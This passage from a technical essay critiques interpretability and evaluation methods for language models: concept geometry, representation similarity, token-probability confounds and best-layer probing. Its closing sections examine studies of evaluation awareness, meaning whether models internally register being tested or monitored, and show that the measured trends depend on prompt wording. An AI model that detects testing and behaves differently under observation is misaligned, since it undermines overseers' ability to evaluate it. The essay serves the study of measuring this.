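where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the unembeddings. This causal inner product is the same as first *whitening* the unembeddings, which stretches and rotates the space until the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction and no correlations between dimensions, and then using ordinary angles. Park and colleagues point out that the assumption allows a whole family of inner products, and that they chose the simplest without a principle for preferring it.

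They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capitalisation and language. Each concept's direction was the average difference between paired words, such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, except for related ones such as the various verb endings. The direction from common words to rarer synonyms is a useful test of the frequency problem. Under the ordinary inner product, it overlapped with many concepts unrelated to frequency, and whitening reduced these overlaps considerably.

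The near-zero values are weak evidence by themselves, because whitening makes the space more uniform and unrelated directions in a uniform space are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps between related concepts are more informative, but subtraction may account for some of them. English-to-French adds the average French word and French-to-German subtracts it. If the averages for the three languages were unrelated and equally long, the cosine would be −0.5 even if the concepts had no other relationship.

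Near-zero inner products are also easy to overinterpret. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) compares concepts using the causal inner product and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. The definition guarantees only the converse, that separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts can also be nearly perpendicular because the space has many dimensions.

The choice of inner product matters in practice. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a sparse autoencoder trained on unembeddings without whitening learned no meaningful features. However, Park and colleagues were surprised to find that the ordinary inner product reflected meaning fairly well in LLaMA-2, and suggest that the starting weights or the training process favour some coordinates over others. Their formula applies only to the last layer, where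 the unembeddings are. They leave open which inner product is right for the middle layers, which most probing studies use.

### Do hierarchies have a special geometry?

In a later paper, Park's group applied whitening to categories such as "animal" and "bird". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, look for a vector a that makes animal words more probable without changing the relative probability of any two animal words, or of any two other words. Such a vector must have the same inner product with every animal word, and with a suitable choice of origin its inner product with all other words is zero. They prove that if vectors like this exist for both "animal" and "bird", then

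a_animal ⊥ (a_bird − a_animal)

The idea is that making the output more about animals should not make it more about birds than about other animals. A set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, is also represented as the polytope whose corners are the categories' vectors. Three categories form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

They tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category they estimated a vector from the unembeddings of its words. The cosine between the parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted.

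Golechha and colleagues disputed the significance of this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). They reran the analysis on categories of emotions, on five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and on random unembeddings instead of a trained model's. The plots showed the same perpendicular directions and polytopes.

Golechha and colleagues argue that if the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening can make all word vectors perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy should satisfy the theorem. Suppose the vocabulary is the letters a to f, and call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". Golechha and colleagues represent "blegg" by the sum of its three word vectors, but the theorem then fails. If each word vector has length 1, the inner product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1 and with itself is 3, so its inner product with "lant"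 minus "blegg" is −2, but the theorem requires 0. The theorem holds if "blegg" is the average of its word vectors, because both inner products are then 1/3. Park and colleagues' scaling amounts to taking the average in this case, so the argument works after this correction.

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't all be perpendicular. Gemma-2B, for example, has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that the vectors are still nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about 1/√2,048 = 0.022, and that the theorem should therefore hold approximately for any categories. This inference is incomplete, because if the child and parent vectors were unrelated directions of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the difference would be −0.71, as in the subtraction example above.

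The missing ingredient is that the word lists are nested. Suppose a parent category has N words, n of which also belong to the child, and all words are perpendicular with length 1. Each vector is the average of its words. Then

child · parent = n / (nN) = 1/N
parent · parent = N / N² = 1/N

The two are equal, so the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent, even if the words have nothing in common. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation in the final version of their paper, with "dog", "sandwich" and "running" as the child and the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond" as the parent. So Golechha and colleagues were right that meaningless hierarchies pass the test, but high dimension produces this result only when the lists are nested.

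Their criticism of the polytopes is simpler. Any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one line. I see nothing in the geometry itself that answers this criticism.

 Finding a polytope therefore says nothing about the model.

The two groups also disagreed about emotions. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and objected that they looked perpendicular in a plot. Park's group replied that the plot showed sadness against the category of all emotions, and that they had never estimated a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the chance level, which fits the idea that both contain a general emotion component. They added that opposites need not have a negative cosine under the causal inner product, because some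 contexts make both words more likely.

### What survives of the original claim

After the criticism, Park and colleagues added several controls. In one, they shuffled the unembeddings across words, which keeps the nested lists but removes all meaning. In another, they estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70 percent of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. They also replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category.

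| Unembeddings | Words used | Cosine of parent with child − parent |
|---|---|---|
| original | all | near 0 |
| shuffled | all | near 0 |
| original | 70% per category | near 0 |
| shuffled | 70% per category | around −0.2 |
| original, random parent | all | far below 0 |

The second row confirms that nesting is enough. The fourth row matches the arithmetic. With 70 percent samples, child · parent still averages 1/N, but parent · parent rises to 1/(0.7N), so the inner product of the parent with the difference becomes negative. The expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter.

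The real evidence is in the third row. If animal words share a direction, leaving out 30 percent of them hardly changes the "animal" vector. The cosine then stays near 0 as long as birds differ from other animals in an unrelated direction. This is a fact about Gemma's vocabulary, but it is less surprising than a special geometry for hierarchies would be. The random-parent control adds little evidence, because unrelated vectors give a cosine of about −0.71 anyway.

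A test on held-out words is more direct. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and projected the remaining 30 percent onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. With shuffled unembeddings, the held-out members also scored near 0. Neither nested lists nor high dimension can explain this result.

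They also intervened on the model by adding the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. This raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06 on average. Individual pairs of reptile and mammal words did shift, with a standard deviation of 1.22. But the change in log odds is just the inner product of the added direction with the difference between two unembeddings, whatever the context, so the experiment measures the same geometry again and doesn't test how the model computes anything.

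The perpendicular pattern also depends on the inner product, since it disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the unembeddings without whitening them.

Word co-occurrence may explain the remaining geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observed that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built artificial embeddings from this rule alone, and Park's test on those embeddings again gave cosines near 0 for true parents and clearly different cosines for shuffled parents.

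The rule also makes a new prediction that the main directions of variation will separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in Word2Vec-style embeddings and in Gemma's unembeddings, much more strongly than in a baseline with shuffled words. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Their theory covers simple word embeddings, and they have not extended it to how large language models learn.

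The perpendicular pattern doesn't carry over to every hierarchy. Gangloff tested mathematical structures, where every field is a ring, for instance, and estimated the vectors from texts about each structure. With Park's estimator, the cosines were −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random parents. If child and parent are equally long and have cosine ρ, the expected value is

cos(child − parent, parent) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

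so a result of −0.675 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.09. Texts about fields are not a subset of the texts about rings, so nested lists could not have pulled the cosine towards 0.

Gangloff's concept vectors reflected how close two structures are in the hierarchy, but not which of them includes the other. Vectors built from the words and word pairs in the same texts reflected closeness at least as well, and once Gangloff removed what these could explain, the concept vectors retained no information about closeness. The model still represented more than word statistics, since a probe could detect whether a given object was an instance of a given structure and word statistics could not. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also finds hierarchical information inside models. It locates this information in low-dimensional subspaces that differ between subject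 areas but have a similar structure, and tests them by intervention.

### Comparing one model with another

Researchers also use geometry to ask whether different models represent the world in the same way. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one learns from text and another from images. Two models usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their vectors directly. Instead, they run the same inputs, or matching ones, through both models and compare how each model's vectors relate to one another.

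A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let K be the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs in one model, after centring, and L the same table for the other. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

It is 1 if the tables are proportional. But it is not 0 for unrelated models. Suppose both models produce independent random vectors with d dimensions. The diagonal entries of each table are then about d, while the others scatter around zero with variance d. Inserting these values gives

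CKA ≈ d / (d + n)

With 1,000 inputs, two sets of noise have a similarity score of 0.09 at 100 dimensions, 0.50 at 1,000 and 0.80 at 4,000. Larger models tend to have wider embeddings, so their similarity scores can rise with model size even if the embeddings have nothing in common.

Researchers often report the score for the best pair of layers, which inflates it further. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 independent random scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

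*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for both width and the choice of layers by calibrating scores against a null model. A simple way to build one is to shuffle how inputs are paired between the two models, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and count how often the shuffled score reaches the real one. After calibration, the evidence that models converge in their overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained significant. The paper presents this as a refinement of the hypothesis and cautions that there is no true scale for checking similarity scores.

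Neighbour overlap, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, is less sensitive to width. With n inputs, it averages k/(n − 1) for unrelated models of any width, which is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,000.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that calculations with random vectors fully explain the effect of width, because real representations are highly structured. They suggest that the directions for different features can be closer to perpendicular in wider models, which reduces interference between features and makes the models' similarities agree more closely. In their experiments, the feature directions found by sparse autoencoders became more nearly perpendicular as width increased, but the raw embeddings did not. If they are right, some of the rise in score with width is real,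 and a comparison should report both the raw score and the score expected by chance.

The choice of inputs also matters. Bangachev and colleagues compared six text-embedding models with six language models on common English words, measuring how much each word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models. Agreement fell as words became rarer, roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. They attribute this to noise, because a model has fewer examples of a rare word to learn from. Subtracting each model's mean vector and rescaling the vectors to equal length also consistently raised agreement. Two studies of the same pair of models can therefore get different scores if one used common words and the other rare ones, or if only one centred its vectors.

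## Token probabilities as evidence

The probability that a model gives to "good" after "Overall, the film was" depends on the preceding review, but also on how common the word is, which words usually follow "was", how the tokeniser splits the alternatives, how many synonyms could appear instead, and how the prompt is worded.

### Three simple predictors

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict models' word probabilities from three quantities:

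- the word's frequency in a large text collection;
- its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the preceding four words in that collection;
- its similarity to the context, measured as the cosine between its embedding and the average embedding of the other words, using embeddings from a separate, simpler method.

They collected more than 150,000 words in natural sentences from the web, keeping only words that were single tokens and sentences that were not in the training data. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three architectures. For each checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression to predict the words' log probabilities from the three quantities.

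At their peak, the regressions explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. These peaks, including the headline figure of 98 percent, came early in training, when models rely most on word frequency. The fit then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, but the three quantities still explained at least half of the variance at the end of training.

Even a regression that explains 98 percent of the variance in log probabilities would leave room for interesting effects, because the variance is across all kinds of words, from "the" to rare nouns. Suppose the log probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. With 98 percent explained, the remainder has a standard deviation of √0.02 × 3 = 0.42, or a factor of 1.5 in probability. With half explained, it has a standard deviation of 2.1, or a factor of about 8. Either remainder could easily contain a review's effect on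 the odds of "good" over "bad".

The unexplained remainder could include longer word sequences, similarities that the simple embeddings miss and non-linear relationships, so it doesn't measure understanding. The explained part doesn't show that the model counts word sequences either, because any good predictor of text will agree with 5-gram probabilities much of the time. Word frequency still improved the regression when 5-gram probability was included, which Michaelov and colleagues interpret as a bias towards common words. Sparse data could also produce this result, because many five-word sequences are too rare to count reliably and a word's overall frequency supplies some of the missing information.

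### Tokens and words

An ideal model would give "hello" the same probability whether the tokeniser keeps it whole or splits it into "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how far real models depart from this. Tokenisers choose their vocabulary partly by frequency, so simply comparing words that are single tokens with words that are not would mix the effect of tokenisation with that of frequency. The paper instead uses the cut-off in common tokenisers, which rank candidate tokens and admit a fixed number, for example the first 32,000. Candidates just above and below the cut-off should be similar in other respects, so a jump in probability there estimates the causal effect of being a single token.

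Representing a string as one token rather than several made it about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters, and up to 17 times as probable in models with fewer than 100 million. Comparing a one-token word with a word that the tokeniser splits therefore favours the one-token word, whatever the context.

Spaces cause another problem. In most current tokenisers the space belongs to the start of the following word, so the model predicts " mat" without predicting whether the word ends there. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example of "I was a matron in France", where the tokeniser splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron". Multiplying the token probabilities gives

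P(matron) = P( mat) × P(ron | mat) ≤ P( mat)

so "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", although people are more often matrons than mats. The probabilities of all words can even add up to more than 1. If the model is certain of " mat" and then certain of "ron", both words get a probability of 1.

Oh and Schuler and, independently, Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, proposed the same correction:

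P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts next | context and word) / P(a new word starts next | context)

For example, suppose the token " mat" has probability 0.001 and is followed by "ron" 90 percent of the time and by a new word 5 percent of the time. If a new word is certain to start at the position of " mat" and after "matron", the corrected probabilities are 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 for "mat" and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for "matron".

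The correction made little difference to average results in earlier research. Pimentel and Meister repeated two analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, and found small but statistically significant changes that did not affect the conclusions. The two teams disagree on whether corrected probabilities predict reading times slightly better or slightly worse, perhaps because their regressions included different control variables. The effect can be larger for individual words, especially at the end of a clause, where the model gives a comma a higher probability than a space.

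### Synonyms and length

A multiple-choice question lists one wording of each answer, but a model spreads its probability over every possible wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Puddle" can then beat "whirlpool bath" even if the model strongly favours some kind of bath.

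Their remedy is to subtract the log probability that the same wording has after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

PMI(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | neutral prompt)

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, in percent, on four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Neutral prompt only | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI |
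|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Guessing would give 20 percent on CommonsenseQA and 25 percent on the others. Without the question, the model does worse than guessing on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the correct answers there tend to have less likely wordings, and PMI helps. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, the wording alone favours the correct answer, and PMI removes this clue. This pattern doesn't hold for every dataset tested. Removing the clue is a drawback for someone who wants a high benchmark score, but it is the purpose of the correction for a researcher who wants to know what the question itself contributed.

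Competition between wordings can't change the outcome if all the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out. With two options at 0.70 and 0.20, the remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.50 even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.02 and "puddle" at 0.03, the remaining 0.95 is far larger than the gap of 0.01, so competition could change which option ranks first.

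Researchers can also add up the probabilities of several spellings of an answer. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) pools "True", "true" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space. This works for short labels, but pooling the first tokens of longer answers can include probability that belongs to wrong answers. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), "Adam" correctly starts the answer "Adam Smith", but the model sometimes continues with "Lambert".

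Length affects the comparison too, because every extra token lowers the total log probability. Dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect. Suppose the tokeniser splits a rare name into four pieces with log probabilities of −6, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, because the rest of the name is obvious after the first piece. Its total of −6.3 is far below the −2 of a one-token alternative, but its average of about −1.6 is higher. Dividing by the number of characters removes this advantage from being split. However, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that the scores of HellaSwag answers still correlated with their length after a similar correction, dividing by the number of bytes.

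No correction has proved best overall. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides scores by the number of characters on five benchmarks and uses PMI on three others. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections on base models, which are trained only to continue text. In models with 2 billion parameters, PMI won 66 percent of comparisons on how clearly the scores stood out from chance, but 18 percent on how steadily they rose during training. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, PMI won 17 percent of comparisons on the first measure. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a correction tested on GPT-3 still works.

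### Instruction-tuned models

A model trained to answer users may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, so the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as its first token may not match the answer it then writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token answers with written answers to survey questions in *My Answer is C*. The two differed 66.2 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3 percent for the 70-billion one. Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method chose "C" about 85 percent of the time for the largest model, whose written answers were spread more evenly.

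Token probabilities and written answers still give different scores in newer models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that on a cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6 percent by token probability and 45.7 percent by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 percent by token probability and 85.9 percent by written answer. Because the gap runs in opposite directions, adding a constant to every model's score can't correct it. The comparison left out GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 because their interfaces did not provide the probabilities.

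Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found the cause of one such failure. Their prompt quoted an exam question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer the question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the exam question. The smallest model typically gave the five numbers a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The scoring program rescaled these values to add up to 1 and returned a normal-looking forecast, but its AUROC for predicting whether the reader answered correctly averaged 0.493.

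Removing the instruction from the quoted question stopped the models from starting their replies with a letter. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUROC to 0.615. The forecasts were still poor, and their squared error was slightly larger than that of a constant 50 percent forecast.

A very small probability can still be useful. A popular software library estimates a model's confidence by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and reading the probability of "True". The prompt labels the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", so Qwen3 models tend to reply with a letter, which leaves little probability for the words. On trivia questions, the probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.473 for predicting whether the answer was correct, but the probability of "True" relative to "False" reached 0.860. The total probability of the two words varied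 for reasons unrelated to correctness, and comparing the words removed this variation.

A high combined probability for the options is not enough either. In a prompt for rating summaries, adding a space before each rating raised the combined probability from about 0.00001 to 0.994 on one model. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so every summary received the same score. Guo and colleagues recommend checking that the options start with different tokens in the actual prompt, and reading the model's unrestricted output.

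Scoring by token probability also causes much of the apparent sensitivity to a prompt's wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Gemma-2 the same science questions in 12 templates. Accuracy scored by token probability ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005.

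A high first-token probability can also reflect a habit of phrasing instead of confidence in the answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on maths problems. Forcing it to start with a much less likely token hardly changed how often it solved the problems.

Scoring the probability of whole statements doesn't depend on how a reply begins, but it seems to measure something different from asking a model questions directly. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned the options of nearly 89,000 questions into statements and checked whether 95 models assigned the highest probability to the true one. Accuracy rose only slowly with model size, and instruction tuning made little difference. When the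 researchers asked the same models the questions directly, accuracy rose steeply with size. Ranking statements therefore underestimates what larger models can answer, perhaps because small differences in wording affect the probabilities much more than truth does.

### The double contrast

A researcher can remove several of these influences at once by comparing two words in two contexts. Let h₁ be the final activation in context c₁ and h₀ the one in context c₀. Within one context c, the softmax denominator cancels, as it did for "good" and "bad" in the first section. Some models also add a fixed bias b to each token's score, so the log-odds of y₁ over y₂ are

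(u₁ − u₂) · h_c + b₁ − b₂

Subtracting the log-odds in c₀ from those in c₁ cancels the biases too:

double contrast = (h₁ − h₀) · (u₁ − u₂)

As an illustration with two dimensions, let "good" have the unembedding (2, 1) and a bias of 0.3, and let "bad" have (1, 0) and no bias. The final activation is (1.0, 0.8) after a positive review and (0.6, 0.5) after a negative one. If the logarithm of the softmax denominator is 5 in the first case and 4 in the second, the numbers are:

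| | After the positive review | After the negative review |
|---|---|---|
| score of "good" | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| score of "bad" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| P(good) | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| P(bad) | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| log-odds of "good" over "bad" | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The model assigns "good" a higher probability than "bad" after both reviews, so classifying by log-odds alone would label the negative review as positive. The probability of "good" hardly differs between the two reviews. The double contrast is 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7, so the odds of "good" over "bad" are about twice as high after the positive review as after the negative one. The formula gives the same result: (0.4, 0.3) · (1, 1) = 0.7.

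If c₀ is the neutral prompt, PMI compares one word's probability across the two contexts, and the difference between two words' PMIs is their double contrast. When a question has two one-token options, choosing the one with the higher PMI is therefore the same as choosing by the sign of the double contrast.

The double contrast removes only what stays constant across the contexts or across the words. Several confounders can remain:

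- **Other differences between the contexts.** A positive review may contain the word "good", which makes the model likelier to repeat it. The contexts should differ in as little else as possible, just as a grammatical minimal pair, in the definition of *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), keeps the intended meaning and introduces a single error.
- **Frequency effects that depend on the context.** Suppose a word's score includes α log f, where f is its frequency and α is larger when the context gives few clues. The double contrast then includes (α₁ − α₀)(log f₁ − log f₂). If one word is ten times as common as the other and α falls from 1 to 0.5, this term is −0.5 × 2.3 = −1.15, more than enough to reverse the result above. Words of similar frequency avoid the problem.
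- **Competition that changes with the context.** An enthusiastic review may shift probability from "good" to "great", which lowers the double contrast although the model has registered the praise. Using several pairs of words helps.
- **Words of several tokens.** Each later token has its own activation and its own denominator, both of which depend on the context and on the word's earlier tokens. Subtraction still removes a fixed penalty for length, but these denominators don't cancel and the result is no longer a single inner product.

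### Why agreement with geometry is weak confirmation

The formula also shows that output probabilities and the geometry of the unembeddings are not independent evidence. Suppose a researcher takes u_good − u_bad as a sentiment direction and finds that activations lie further along it after positive reviews than after negative ones. Finding that positive reviews also raise the odds of "good" over "bad" would not be separate confirmation, because both measurements are the same inner product. The cosine between h₁ − h₀ and u₁ − u₂ is the double contrast divided by the lengths of the two differences, so the cosine and the double contrast always have the same sign.

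The double contrast is safer to report than the cosine because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the example above, the cosine is 0.99. If we change coordinates as in the earlier example, by adding the second coordinate of each unembedding to the first and adjusting the activations to match, the differences become (2, 1) and (0.4, −0.1). The cosine drops to 0.76, but the inner product, which equals the double contrast, is still 0.7.

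Testing more words adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose the researcher finds that the direction from "terrible" to "excellent" is similar to the one from "bad" to "good", and then finds that reviews affect the odds of both pairs in the same way. We can write the new direction as k(u_good − u_bad) + r, where r is the part perpendicular to the original direction. The double contrast for the new pair is then

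k × (double contrast for "good" and "bad") + (h₁ − h₀) · r

If the two directions are exactly parallel, r is zero and the pairs must agree for every review. Otherwise, only the last term can make them disagree, so only that term adds new information about the reviews.

The unembeddings are the same for every text, so any difference between two reviews must come from the activations. A double contrast can therefore still show that the model responds to a review. Evidence from outside this formula would add more, such as a probe trained on star ratings at a middle layer, which gets its direction from labels rather than the unembeddings. The probe won't necessarily agree with the word odds, although the two are still related because later layers build on the same activations.

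## The experimenter's choices of prompt, layer and pipeline

A typical probing study trains a probe at every layer and reports the best one. It also uses one set of prompts, one way of combining the tokens' activations and one rule for which tokens to ignore, though another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently. In some published measurements, these choices affect the result more than switching to a different model does.

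### The best of many layers

Suppose a model has 36 layers, none of which carries the property, and a researcher tests each layer at the 5 percent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so tests at different layers are not independent. If the 36 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. Nobody knows the effective number of independent layers in advance, so the researcher has to estimate the effect of choosing the best layer from a null model that includes the same search.

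*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how high the best probe score across layers can get by chance in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The probes used activations to classify whether a prompt asked about a famous athlete or an invented one, with 42 names of each kind. Brzezinka reported the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. With this scoring and so few names, a single measure fixed in advance would average about 0.55 on random labels. Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time retraining the probes at every layer and keeping the best score. These best scores averaged about 0.65, and 5 percent of them exceeded a threshold of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A best-layer score of 0.70 could therefore be due to chance, even though it is well above 0.5.

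The real probes scored 0.99 or more. They still scored 0.977 to 0.993 when Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, so layer selection does not explain their success. Probes that predicted whether the model would describe a famous athlete correctly did much worse. In five of eleven settings, they scored below even a floor based on a single shuffle.

Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data can change a conclusion about where information lies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, compared the two approaches in 36 cases. Using validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine cases, it removed the apparent advantage of a middle layer over the output.

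Dividing the significance level by the number of layers, the simple correction described earlier, is cruder but valid however strongly the layers correlate. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of whether models detect underspecified questions, the weakest main result was an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples. Its p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ is far below the corrected threshold of 0.05/49, or about 0.001. Layer selection is mainly a danger when scores are modest and samples are small.

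### Forking paths

A researcher can have the same problem after running only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for choices such as which cases to exclude. If the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data, the usual p-value is valid. But often the result is T(y; φ(y)), because the researcher would have made other choices if the data had looked different.

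Their example is a study of whether the subject of a maths problem, health care or the military, affects how well Democrats and Republicans solve it. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher need not test both, because they can see which comparison to make from a glance at the data.

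A researcher who sees a noisy probing curve might switch from the last token to an average over tokens, or leave out a model family that behaves strangely. Each decision may have a good reason, but the reader sees only one test and can't tell how many others the researcher would have found equally reasonable.

### A sample of one prompt

Prompts are samples too, although researchers rarely treat them that way. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares two titles for an imaginary brain-scanning paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Both titles describe the same experiment, but the second generalizes to thousands of untested words. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect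 fallacy. Scanning more people doesn't correct it, because the three nouns may differ from the three verbs in some way unrelated to grammar.

Studies of evaluation awareness do the same when they build a direction using only one wording to tell the model it is being tested, then treat the resulting score as a fact about the model. Noël's study, mentioned earlier for its word-count classifier, measured how much the score depends on that wording.

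### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël wrote six prompts that frame a task as an evaluation and six that frame it as ordinary use, making 36 pairs. The task text was identical in every condition. For each pair and each layer, Noël computed the difference-of-means direction and tested it on the standard set of 400 test and deployment prompts. A model's score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

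The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three pairs that differ only in their deployment framing. The evaluation framing, which is the same in all three, told the model that human supervisors were monitoring the session.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent in the middle of a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
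| service that answers an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first pair would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who used the third would report that it shrinks. The third pair's result depends entirely on the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

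Chance alone could produce a range this wide. When two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are measured on only four models, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely, so 36 such correlations would cover nearly the whole range. Splitting the test items into halves and fitting the slope of score against size separately on each half gives better evidence. Across the 36 pairs, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set of items. The trend therefore changes with the framing in a repeatable way that random variation between test items doesn't explain.

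Noël's paper discloses that the criterion for analyzing these halves changed after the first result was known. The original criterion required the sign of the trend to agree across halves at least 75 percent of the time, but agreement was 70 percent. Noël then switched to a criterion that used only the quarter of framings with the steepest slopes, which changed the verdict on the same data. The final version uses the reliability of the slopes, with the threshold set at the start.

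The directions themselves also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different task items had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs, some of which shared one framing. Noël estimates that 27 percent of the variance in the directions is common to all pairs, 40 percent is specific to the evaluation framing and 32 percent to the deployment framing. By this estimate, directions with no framing in common would have a cosine of only about 0.27. That is still far above chance in a space of this size, so the framings do have some shared effect, but most of each direction comes from the particular wording.

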